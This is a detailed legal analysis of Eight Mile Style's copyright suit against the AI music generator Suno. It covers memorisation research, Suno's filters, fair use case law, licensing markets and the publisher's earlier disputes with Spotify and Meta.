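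Suno has not published a comparable test. Few developers measure memorisation, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), which also cites research on one type of audio generator in which memorisation increased as the training set became smaller. If the same is true of Suno, its collection of tens of millions of recordings should make it less likely to memorise an average song, but it might still memorise a hit that appears in the collection hundreds of times.

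Lyrics can also lead a model towards an artist's general sound. Vohra and colleagues gave ACE-Step 1.5, another downloadable generator, the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, with the artists' own names removed. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each artist from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing and 8.5% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. Among hip-hop artists, its accuracy averaged 58.5%, compared with 5% by chance.

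The finished audio contained much less of this information. Without seeing the lyrics, a classifier identified the artist 10.9% of the time from the generated songs, compared with 44.9% from the original recordings. ACE-Step's developers have not documented its training data, so the researchers could not confirm that it included the original songs.

If Suno works in a similar way, supplied lyrics could make an output sound somewhat like Eminem even when nobody names him and the music copies none of his songs. Suno could use this to explain a vague resemblance, but it would be a poor explanation for a distinctive sequence of notes from one song, because an artist's general style does not determine that sequence.

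### Suno's safeguards

Suno says its service generates new music and has measures to prevent imitation. According to Loupia (2026), in *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes*, Eight Mile Style alleges that the service copies Eminem's lyrics even though it blocks artists' names. Suno also filters lyrics, and *Bob's Confetti* includes a screenshot of the filter rejecting a request because the lyrics "contain copyrighted material".

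Both filters examine what the user types, so they can block a famous lyric that someone pastes in but not a melody or lyric that the model produces and the user never entered. To catch those, Suno would have to compare finished songs with existing ones before releasing them. Reports of the suit do not indicate whether it does.

The "Lose Yourself" track is awkward for Suno whether or not the user supplied the full lyrics. If the user did, the lyric filter either failed or was not yet in place; if not, some part of Suno's system already had the words. The date of the output and the version of the service would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the press accounts include neither.

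Suno may argue that the publisher obtained its examples through persistent efforts that no ordinary customer would make. OpenAI argued something similar in 2024, when it accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. The argument is much stronger against claims about the scale of infringement than against claims about training. If a hundred attempts failed and the next produced a distinctive melody that nobody had supplied, the failures would suggest that customers rarely receive copies, but they would not explain where the melody came from.

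Klein does not identify the public denials that the amended complaint calls "false". One clear copy would disprove a statement that Suno's service never reproduces existing songs, but a few copies would not disprove a statement that the service is designed to make original music. Outputs cannot disprove a statement that Suno's training is lawful, because that depends on how a court applies fair use.

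A misleading statement by Suno could help show that any infringement was willful, but it would not by itself entitle Eight Mile Style to damages, because the publisher's reported claims do not include false advertising. Internal tests showing that Suno's staff knew the model reproduced protected songs, while the company publicly denied it, would help the publisher argue for a higher award. Suno could point to its filters as evidence that it tried to prevent copying. The publisher would probably reply that Suno would not have built a filter for copyrighted lyrics unless it expected users to copy songs. However, federal evidence rules limit the use of precautions taken after the harm to prove fault.

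## Fair use and the market for music licences

A finding of fair use would defeat Eight Mile Style's infringement claims even if Suno copied all 269 compositions. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of the work the defendant used, and the effect of the use on the work's value or potential market. Judges weigh the factors together, and the defendant must prove fair use.

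Downloading and keeping songs, training a model on them, and giving a customer a track with Eminem's lyrics are separate uses, so the fair use result can differ for each. Suno could win on training and still lose on the other two.

### The 2025 rulings on books

In June 2025, two judges in the Northern District of California, where Eight Mile Style has sued, ruled days apart on AI models trained on books. Both ruled for the AI company on training, but they disagreed about what kinds of market harm count against fair use.

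In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared training to a person reading books to learn to write, and found it highly transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. The authors who sued did not allege that Anthropic's model, Claude, had given users infringing copies, and Alsup noted that such outputs would have made it a different case. To their fear of a flood of competing books, he answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well also produces competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

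Anthropic had bought and scanned some of the books and downloaded more than seven million others from pirate libraries. Alsup approved the scanning but not the pirate collection. BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic* quotes his conclusion that a "permanent, general-purpose library was not itself a fair use excusing Anthropic's piracy". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported that the claims over pirated copies were heading for trial, but the parties then settled.

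Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. He agreed that training was highly transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little effort. He called this harm market dilution, which occurs when generated books reduce demand for books written by people, even if none copies an existing book. He thought it would make unlicensed training unlawful in many cases.

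Meta won anyway, because the authors suing it had barely argued dilution and had no meaningful evidence of it. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering" (2026). Chhabria considered it relevant that Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries, but this did not decide the case because Meta had downloaded them to train its model.

YouTube, Suno's main known source, differs from a pirate library because labels and publishers authorise much of the music there, though only for streaming. Under Alsup's approach, Eight Mile Style would want to prove that Suno kept its downloads as a permanent collection for other uses. Chhabria's approach puts less weight on the source and more on evidence of lost sales or licences.

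Neither ruling binds the judge in the Eight Mile Style case. A decision from the Supreme Court or the Ninth Circuit would, but none on AI training has been reported. According to Contreras, the fair use ruling in *Kadrey* had not gone to an early appeal by July 2026, and a trial was scheduled on other issues.

### The first appeals ruling on AI training

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected a fair use defence to AI training on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos with sample questions, many based on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the use was not fair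 because Ross aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

Ross's search engine returned only passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and none of Thomson Reuters' writing. Ross still lost, which helps Eight Mile Style answer the argument that training is fair use whenever the finished product doesn't copy anything.

Suno can reply that its model produces new music, whereas Ross's produced nothing new. The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A California judge can adopt the Third Circuit's reasoning or ignore it. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit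 affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

### The lyrics cases against Anthropic

The closest case to Eight Mile Style's in the same district is a suit over song lyrics brought against Anthropic by the music publishers of Universal, Concord and ABKCO, which also own compositions. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using their lyrics while the case continued, but she did not decide whether the use was fair. The publishers had argued that Anthropic was damaging their market for licences. Lee replied that they were asking her to define that market while the "threshold question of fair use remains unsettled", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters.

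A year later the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed their lyrics. Their motion covers 499 songs and both training and outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic also filed a motion, arguing that training on lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The digital rights group EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) supports Anthropic. Trade bodies for publishers, labels and songwriters filed a brief supporting the publishers.

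Anthropic also said it had no particular need for these lyrics. The publishers replied in August that, if so, it could not justify copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). Suno faces the same difficulty, because playing down the importance of Eminem's songs to its model would weaken its reason for copying them, while calling them important would strengthen the case that it should have paid.

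Lee's comments in court have favoured each side at different times. On 21 October 2026 she appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges' questions are a poor guide to their rulings, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's case tracker, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, lists no decision yet.

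In a separate suit, a California judge dismissed publishers' claims that Anthropic and its chief executive had taken the lyrics of more than 20,000 songs, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The ruling came on 4 November, two days before Eight Mile Style reportedly sued Suno. The publishers may amend their complaint.

A decision by Lee on the 499 songs would be the closest precedent, though not binding. If the losing side appealed, the Ninth Circuit's decision would be binding.

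### The labels' cases in Massachusetts

The first fair use ruling about Suno may come from the suit that the labels filed in Massachusetts in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner has settled, leaving Universal and Sony as plaintiffs. They allege that Suno infringed their copyrights by copying their recordings for training, and they can now also pursue the circumvention claim.

Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) said in June that a fair use ruling was expected that summer. At the end of October, the parties were still waiting for summary judgment, a decision a judge can make without a trial when the important facts are undisputed.

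Universal and Sony filed their second suit, over the further 60,202 recordings, on 18 September 2026. According to PayAuthors, the labels say they named only 560 recordings at first, as examples, because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on. The new complaint repeats the circumvention claim and makes separate infringement claims for recordings made before and after 1972, because different federal rules apply to the older ones. Saylor, who had suggested a separate suit, is hearing both cases.

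The labels also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest models, v6, on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). In general, a developer could do this by training a new model on songs generated by an old one. The new training files would contain no commercial recordings, but the new model could still learn what the old one had learned from such recordings.

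The v6 theory could be useful to Eight Mile Style if such generated songs repeated its lyrics or melodies, because each song would then contain a new copy of the composition. If the songs contained only general patterns from rap, the publisher would have no infringement claim over them, but it could still sue over the copies Suno made for the older models.

Besides fair use, Suno has pleaded copyright misuse, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Misuse is a defence against owners who use a copyright to gain control over something it does not cover, for example by restricting competition. A misuse defence based on the major labels' conduct would not automatically work against a small Michigan publisher.

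PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. If Suno won that ruling, Eight Mile Style could still contest fair use, because it is not a party to the Massachusetts cases. If Suno lost and the judgment became final, Eight Mile Style could ask the California judge to stop Suno from arguing the same issue again. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), at the judge's discretion and only when the issues match. Suno would answer that they don't match, because the market for compositions differs from the market for recordings.

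### The purpose of the copying

In its 2024 answer to the labels' suit, Suno argued that fair use covers copying music in a technical process the public never sees in order to create new, non-infringing songs. Its best binding precedent is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use even though those games competed with Sega's. Suno can argue that it also copied protected works to learn things nobody owns, such as how a rapper's rhythm fits a beat, and then made new works that compete lawfully.

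Eight Mile Style could answer that Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of Sega's code, whereas Suno could have trained on licensed music, commissioned new recordings or used songs whose copyright had expired. A model built that way might have been worse or more expensive, but it would still have been possible to build.

The publisher can also cite *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that new expression alone did not make a use fair. The Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The Court held that this use shared the purpose of the photograph Warhol had based the portrait on, since both illustrated magazine stories about Prince. Suno's songs entertain listeners, as Eight Mile Style's do. Claude and Meta's model can write computer code or summarise a contract, so their purpose is further from a novel's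 than Suno's is from a song's.

An older Supreme Court case, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), also supports the publisher, because Suno did not copy "Stan" to comment on it. The case concerned 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The court said a parody needs to borrow from the song it mocks, but someone who borrows "to avoid the drudgery in working up something fresh" has a weaker claim to fair use.

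For training, this factor probably favours Suno, because both judges who ruled in 2025 found training transformative despite possible competition with the originals. Suno's argument on this factor is weaker than Anthropic's or Meta's was. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* observed that the judges in the Ross appeal seemed sceptical of fair use for a system that served the same end function as the original, and a judge could find that Suno does the same.

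The same arguments would give little protection to a track that repeats the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" word for word. In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), which binds the judge in California, the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a company whose karaoke device displayed song lyrics. The company said the display helped people learn to sing, but the court treated the device as a commercial product that used whole lyrics for much the same purpose as anyone else who sells them.

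### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

The second factor favours Eight Mile Style because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, and song lyrics are highly creative. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, Bloomberg Law, 2026) contrasted the relatively uncreative headnotes in Ross with the works in suits against generative AI companies. Suno could argue that it used the songs only for their unprotected patterns. Meta made a similar argument about books, and Chhabria rejected it because the patterns a model learns from prose depend on how the author chose to write it. Patterns in rhymes also depend on the writer's choices. But this factor rarely decides a case. It favoured the authors in both 2025 rulings on books but did not change the result on training.

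The third factor is how much of each work Suno used, and it probably used all of it for training. Suno's best argument is that copying a whole work can be reasonable when the purpose requires it. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted this for books, because a model learns more from complete texts than from extracts. A music generator likewise has to learn how a song moves from verse to chorus and how it ends.

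Eight Mile Style would argue that even if Suno needed whole songs, it did not need these particular songs, because it could train on complete works by people who had agreed to that use. Suno probably collected several recordings of each hit, and the publisher could also ask why it needed live and karaoke versions of "Without Me" as well as the original. Suno could answer that the different performances taught the model different things about singing and production.

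Courts also consider how much of the work the public receives, so the reported outputs matter. In the case against Meta, its model could not be made to produce more than about 50 words from the plaintiffs' books. If Suno gave customers several hundred words of an Eminem song's lyrics in order, this factor would weigh against Suno for that song. For songs that no output repeats, the evidence would show only internal copies.

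### Copies, competition and lost income

The fourth factor concerns the market for the songs, and the parties will probably focus much of their argument on it. The simplest harm occurs when a customer uses an infringing output instead of paying for the original. For example, an advertiser might generate a new version of "Lose Yourself" instead of asking the publisher for a licence. *Campbell* supports counting such losses. The Supreme Court sent that case back to the lower courts partly because they had no evidence on whether 2 Live Crew had harmed the market for an ordinary rap version of Orbison's song.

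Suno would reply that few customers receive such outputs and that nobody who wants to hear Eminem would settle for a synthetic singer. This reply is stronger against the first kind of loss than the second, because a company that wants a cheap cover for an advertisement may not care who sings it.

Dilution is harder to prove, especially for songs this famous. Chhabria suggested that AI-generated mysteries would probably not hurt sales of Agatha Christie's novels but might stop the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Eminem's early hits are like Christie's novels, because a listener looking for "The Real Slim Shady" will not settle for an unfamiliar song in the same style. A less famous rapper would therefore be a better plaintiff for this theory.

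Eight Mile Style could avoid this problem by pointing to streaming royalties, because services generally divide a pool of money according to each song's share of listening. If a service pays $1 million a month for compositions and the publisher's catalogue accounts for 0.1% of streams, the publisher receives $1,000. If AI-generated tracks then add enough streams to make up 5% of the total, and the service counts them when it divides the money, the publisher's payment falls to $950, even though people listen to Eminem as much as before. The publisher would still have to show how much of the 5% came from Suno, and that the pool did not grow to make up the difference.

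Suno could also argue that copying the 269 songs caused no dilution, because removing them from a collection of tens of millions would hardly change its model. That argument would let a company copy any number of works as long as no single one mattered. The publisher could respond that under *Campbell*, courts must consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread.

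Binding authority on dilution slightly favours Suno. In *Sega*, the Ninth Circuit did not treat competition from new, non-infringing games as a reason to reject fair use. But the defendant, Accolade, made only a handful of games, and the court had no reason to consider a machine that could make millions of them. The US Copyright Office endorsed the dilution theory in a May 2025 draft report on AI training, but judges do not have to follow the report.

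### Licences for AI music

Eight Mile Style could also argue that Suno avoided paying a fee that other AI companies pay. Warner Music Group granted Suno a licence in November 2025, when it settled its lawsuit against the company. The two companies announced that Suno would replace its models with licensed ones in 2026, and that artists and songwriters could choose whether to allow the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. Warner owns the music publisher Warner Chappell as well as record labels, so the reference to compositions suggests that the agreement covers more than recordings. The companies did not publish the full terms, but the agreement does not give Suno rights in songs that Warner does not control.

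Deals with Suno's competitors provide clearer evidence of a market for compositions:

- Universal's October 2025 settlement with Udio came with licences for both recordings and publishing.
- Klay, a start-up, announced agreements in November 2025 with the recording and publishing arms of Universal, Sony and Warner.
- ElevenLabs, best known for synthetic voices, launched a music generator in August 2025 after making a deal with the publisher Kobalt.
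- The Swedish songwriters' society STIM introduced a collective licence for AI training in September 2025.

The agreements with Klay, ElevenLabs and STIM are the most useful to Eight Mile Style because none of them settled a lawsuit. A company being sued may pay for a licence it believes it does not need, to end the case. Suno can therefore argue that the price Warner obtained reflects the cost of litigation rather than the value of training on its songs. That argument is harder to make about a company that bought rights before it launched.

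Even those deals may cover more than training. A music company can also supply clean audio files, permission to use artists' voices, and publicity. If a developer pays one fee for everything, the fee does not show what the developer would have paid to train on a composition alone. Eight Mile Style would need the contracts, or testimony from the people who negotiated them, to work out how much of the fee was for each part.

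Who should receive the money is also in dispute. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlements, according to Tech Times. The suit does not help decide whether Suno needed a licence from Eight Mile Style, but it is a reminder that money paid to a music company for recordings may never reach the song's owner.

Independent publishers have mostly dealt with Suno in court. Round Hill and Reservoir, like Eight Mile Style, allege that it used their compositions without permission. No report of the Eminem suit mentions either side trying to negotiate a licence beforehand. An offer from Eight Mile Style to license AI training at a stated price would make its loss easier to prove. A refusal to license anyone would make the lost fee look more theoretical, though it would not make Suno's copying fair.

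### The circularity objection

Suno objects that this evidence is circular. Every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a licence fee. If that alone counted as market harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, including parodies and book reviews. The owner is entitled to a fee only if the use required permission, which is what the court must decide.

In both 2025 rulings in Northern California, the judges accepted this objection. Alsup held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market for licensing their books as training material. Chhabria also refused to count the lost licence fees, though he was much more sympathetic to authors on dilution. Judge Lee expressed a similar concern in a remark about an undefined licensing market. Eight Mile Style would have to persuade its judge to disagree with colleagues in the same district.

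The trial court in Ross took the opposite view. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", a line quoted in Sag's (2025) critical analysis, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*. On appeal, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the Third Circuit found that a market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters was using the headnotes to train its own products, and the court did not think the lack of licences to outsiders disproved the market.

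*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about a company that photocopied scientific articles for its researchers, partly answers the objection. The Second Circuit counted lost licence fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Publishers already had a system for licensing photocopies, so Texaco's failure to pay counted as a loss. No such market exists for permission to mock a song, because few songwriters would sell it. The reasoning is still partly circular, since people may buy licences only because they fear that a court will require them.

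The Ninth Circuit has also protected markets that were still developing. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), it held that free file sharing harmed the record companies' plans to sell downloads, even though that business was new. It added that a lack of harm to an established market did not deprive owners of the right to develop another. The decision does not settle the question here, because Napster's users wanted the songs themselves and Suno wanted to train a model. But it gives Eight Mile Style a binding case to cite against *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

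One problem with Suno's objection is that if courts ignore licence fees until a market is well established, a company can help keep the market small by refusing to pay. The music deals of 2025 make the publisher's argument stronger than it would have been in 2023, when Suno was collecting much of its data and few comparable licences were available. Suno could ask the court to judge its early copying by the market as it stood then. The publisher would answer that the statute refers to the potential market, and that the later deals show what that potential was.

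### Measured displacement

No published study appears to have measured how much listening or licensing income Suno's songs have taken from songs by people. The labels' second complaint cites a report by Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. Although this is strong evidence of supply, it is weak evidence of lost income because most uploaded songs have very few listeners. In mid-2025 Deezer estimated that fully AI-generated tracks accounted for about 0.5% of streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent, with automated accounts playing the tracks to generate royalties. AI tracks' share of streams may have risen considerably since then.

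Other figures are predictions, including a 2024 study's estimate that generative AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. The study was done for CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' societies, whose members have an interest in a high estimate. A forecast about all music also cannot show how Suno affected one publisher. In *Poseidon v Suno*, the plaintiff alleges that the company used its work to "supplant" it in the marketplace, but does not quantify the effect.

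Thomson Reuters had more direct evidence, since some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross and Ross's executives hoped their product would be a substitute. Eight Mile Style's equivalent would be evidence that a film producer or advertiser considered licensing an Eminem song but used a Suno track instead. Suno's customer surveys and marketing plans might also show whether it expected to replace licensed music. Suno would probably affect income from background music sooner than income from famous songs, since buyers of background music often care more about price and mood than about the artist.

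An economist could look for a wider effect by comparing income from the kinds of music Suno imitates well with income from the kinds it imitates badly, before and after the service became popular. If income fell more for the first group, competition from generated songs would be one explanation. The economist would still have to rule out changes in taste and streaming prices, and separate Suno's effect from that of Udio and other generators.

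In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that a defendant claiming fair use must prove the absence of market harm, so a lack of evidence does not automatically favour Suno. But Meta met that burden in *Kadrey* with expert evidence that its model had not reduced the authors' sales, and the authors had little evidence to rebut it. If Suno produces a similar analysis of Eminem's catalogue, Eight Mile Style will need royalty records or an expert study of its own.

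## What Eight Mile Style's suits against Spotify and Meta show

Before it sued Suno, Eight Mile Style sued Spotify in 2019 and Meta in 2025, both over most of its catalogue. It lost the Spotify case in 2024, even though the judge found that Spotify had no licence for the songs. One of its four claims against Meta survived Meta's motion to dismiss. Spotify and Meta both argued that they had permission to use the songs. Suno has not said that it had permission, but it could still question who owns the songs, why Eight Mile Style waited to sue, and whether the complaint gives enough detail.

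### The Spotify suit

Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated sued Spotify in Nashville in August 2019. Their *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2019) says they owned compositions that Eminem had written "in whole or in part". The case involved 242 compositions, according to Rotstein's *Eight Mile Style v. Spotify* (2024), an alert from the law firm MSK. A court could have awarded at most $150,000 in statutory damages for each composition, or $36.3 million in total.

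The dispute concerned mechanical licences, which allow a company to reproduce a composition in a recording or a stream. US law lets a streaming service get one without the owner's consent, at an official rate. Until the Music Modernization Act of 2018 changed the system, the service had to send the owner a notice for each song. Spotify hired the Harry Fox Agency, a licensing clearing house, to send these notices. Eight Mile Style added the agency as a defendant in its *First Amended Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2020).

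The agency sent many of the notices to the wrong company. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Spotify USA Inc* (2024) traces the error to 2009, when Kobalt, the administrator that handled Eight Mile Style's licences and royalties, registered the songs with the agency in its own name. In 2011 the exclusive power to grant US mechanical licences passed to Bridgeport Music, a close affiliate of Eight Mile Style, but nobody corrected the agency's records. Spotify launched in the United States that year. It paid royalties for the songs to Kobalt, which passed them on to Eight Mile Style.

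In 2016 Kobalt joined an industry settlement with Spotify and then signed a blanket licence with the company. Neither agreement listed the songs it covered, and Spotify came to believe that they covered Eminem's.

Judge Aleta Trauger ruled on 15 August 2024 that Kobalt could not license the songs because Bridgeport held that power. Spotify could not claim that Kobalt had misled it by appearing to have the power, because there was no evidence that Spotify thought in 2016 that it was licensing these songs. Trauger also rejected the argument that Eight Mile Style had implicitly licensed the songs by accepting royalties. She called Spotify's handling of royalties "seriously flawed", according to Complete Music Update's *Eight Mile Style's rights had "fallen into confusion" says judge* (2024).

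### Why the publisher still lost

Trauger ruled for Spotify because of equitable estoppel, which stops a party from profiting from a situation it knowingly allowed to continue. Spotify had to show that Eight Mile Style knew about the infringement and either meant Spotify to rely on its inaction or gave Spotify reason to think so. Spotify also had to show that it did not know the true facts, and that it relied on Eight Mile Style's conduct and was harmed as a result.

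On the first point, Trauger found it "close to unthinkable" that the publisher had not known. Spotify had streamed the publisher's most valuable songs billions of times, and the publisher had monitored and promptly sued other infringers. It also knew that the Harry Fox Agency's database named the wrong administrator. Eight Mile Style said it had assumed there was a licence, perhaps through Universal, Eminem's record label. Trauger did not accept this, partly because the publisher had taken the opposite position in an earlier, highly public lawsuit that it settled. Suspecting infringement and choosing not to investigate would also have been enough for estoppel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spotify Defeats Eminem Publisher's Copyright Infringement Claims* (2024).

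On the second, Trauger saw no legitimate business reason for the delay. She thought a letter demanding that Spotify stop would have led to negotiations, but a licence would almost certainly have paid less than a lawsuit. The timing also looked deliberate to her. Under the 2018 Act, a streaming service that met certain conditions owed only ordinary royalties for past unlicensed streams. Eight Mile Style could have avoided that limit by suing earlier. Instead it sued after the limit took effect and challenged it as unconstitutional, a challenge Feldberg noted in *Eminem's Publisher Sues Spotify For Copyright Infringement* (2019). Trauger concluded that the publisher wanted a fight over the new law to strengthen its position in settlement talks. She left the constitutional question for another case.

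On the third, she found Spotify's confusion plausible because music companies often sign blanket licences without knowing exactly which songs they cover. The publisher pointed to informal emails questioning the rights, but these had gone to employees of the Harry Fox Agency, and Trauger did not treat them as a warning to Spotify. On the fourth, she considered the harm obvious from the size of the possible damages.

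The third finding was generous to Spotify, a large company that had hired a specialist to get its licences right. But Trauger objected to more than the publisher's delay in suing. She said it had made a "strategic choice" to "manufacture infringement damages", words quoted in *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs* (2024) from Mayer Brown, which represented Spotify. The Supreme Court held in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014) that delay alone generally does not bar a copyright claim filed within the three-year limit, though estoppel still can.

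Trauger also ordered Kobalt to cover Spotify's legal fees, because Kobalt had guaranteed in the 2016 licence that it had the right to license every song it administered. Kobalt said it did not administer these songs' US mechanical rights. Trauger replied that Kobalt did administer the songs "in some sense", since it collected their royalties and granted some other licences. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and Michigan, refused to hear an early appeal by Kobalt, according to MLex's *US Sixth Circuit* (2025).

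In December 2025 Spotify and Eight Mile Style told the trial court and the Sixth Circuit that they were dropping their dispute, as Varona reported in *Eminem's Publisher, Spotify Sort Out Copyright Dispute* (2025). The estoppel ruling does not bind the judge in the Suno case, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed it.

### The Meta suit and the disputed licence

Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated sued Meta in Michigan on 30 May 2025. They alleged that Meta had copied 243 compositions into the music libraries of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where users pick songs for their posts. The mechanical licence available to Spotify does not cover music in videos, so Meta needed permission from the publisher or its agent.

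Meta's claim to have that permission depends on a 2020 deal with Audiam, a licensing agency. Eight Mile Style's *Complaint* (2025) quotes emails from the negotiations. On 1 May 2020 Audiam sent Facebook a list of all its publisher clients, which did not include Eight Mile Style or Martin Affiliated. In June a Facebook executive asked Audiam about Eight Mile Style, but Audiam's reply did not mention the publisher. Facebook and Eight Mile Style later discussed a direct licence but did not reach an agreement.

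A week before the lawsuit, Audiam wrote to Eight Mile Style that it had not claimed to represent the publisher under its agreements with Meta. Audiam also said it had left the publisher's songs out of the data it sent to Meta after the first deal.

Meta also cites a 2025 letter from Audiam, possibly the same one. According to Complete Music Update's *Meta seeks dismissal of Eminem copyright lawsuit* (2025), Meta says the letter confirms that an Audiam representative told the company in 2020 that Audiam was authorised to represent Eight Mile Style in direct negotiations. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can have permission to negotiate a licence and never complete one. The missing song data favours the publisher, as does Meta's statement to the Los Angeles Times that it was negotiating in good faith when Eight Mile Style sued. However, a company that already has a licence might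 also negotiate to renew or extend it.

Eight Mile Style complained to Meta before suing, which it had not done with Spotify. It says Meta then removed "Lose Yourself" from its libraries but left up a cover, a piano version and a karaoke version. Because the publisher had asked Meta to stop, an estoppel defence would be harder to make, though Meta could still ask why the publisher hadn't objected sooner.

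### The June 2026 ruling

Meta asked the court to dismiss the complaint as "long on rhetoric" but "remarkably short on specifics", because it detailed infringement of only two songs. Judge Brandy McMillion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in her *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2026). The publisher had alleged that Meta stored all 243 songs in its libraries, and storing a song without permission can infringe the right to reproduce it. She wrote that Meta could tell from even two examples what it was accused of doing. She did not require the publisher to say who had copied each song, or when and where.

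McMillion did not decide whether Meta had a licence. She mentioned the dispute over Audiam in a footnote and noted that Meta had conceded the dispute made no difference to the motion. Meta did not contest the publisher's ownership of the songs at this stage, but it could later.

The other three claims sought to hold Meta responsible for copying by its users, and McMillion dismissed them all. She held that inducement, or encouraging others to infringe, was a way of proving contributory infringement rather than a separate claim. On contributory infringement, she relied on *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court held in March 2026 that an internet provider was not liable for its subscribers' piracy. Under *Cox*, a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, which can be shown by its encouraging infringement or tailoring the service to it. Knowing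 that some users will infringe is not enough. Eight Mile Style had described Meta's tools for reusing music, which also had lawful uses, but had not described any particular user's copying.

The vicarious claim failed because the publisher had not shown how Meta profited directly from its users' infringement, though McMillion accepted that Meta could stop or limit it. Meta's advertising and subscription income could have come from many things besides Eminem's songs. The publisher kept its direct infringement claim, and McMillion told Meta to answer it by 7 July 2026.

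This ruling may explain why no secondary claim has been reported in the Suno suit, filed less than five months later. If the publisher added one, it would have a better argument about profit than it had against Meta, because Suno charges many users for generating songs, but it would still have to connect that income to infringing songs. To prove contributory infringement, it would have to overcome Suno's argument that its service has many lawful uses and that its filters discourage copying.

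Such claims can survive in Northern California, where Judge Eumi Lee allowed Strike 3 Holdings to proceed with direct, contributory and vicarious claims against Meta in June 2026, according to MLex's *US judge sustains claims that Meta pirated pornographic content for AI* (2026). Strike 3 accuses Meta of pirating its films to develop AI, which is quite different from a customer generating a song.

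### "Notoriously litigious"

When Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit, it also called Eight Mile Style "notoriously litigious" and cited Trauger's criticism of the publisher, Bloomberg Law reported. Eight Mile Style had sued Facebook in 2013 over an advertisement, and the parties agreed to end that case within a year. It also sued a Michigan Ford dealership over the use of Eminem's songs in social media posts and later settled, according to Complete Music Update.

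Eight Mile Style portrays itself as a small company facing a much richer one. In a filing quoted in Fisher's *Eminem's Publisher Slams Meta Amid Legal Battle Over Alleged Copyright Infringement*, its lawyer, Richard Busch, wrote that Meta "objectively knew" it had no licence and could use a "war of attrition" to force a smaller opponent to give in. The publisher also called Meta's request for dismissal "dilatory", meaning intended to cause delay, according to Law360's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*.

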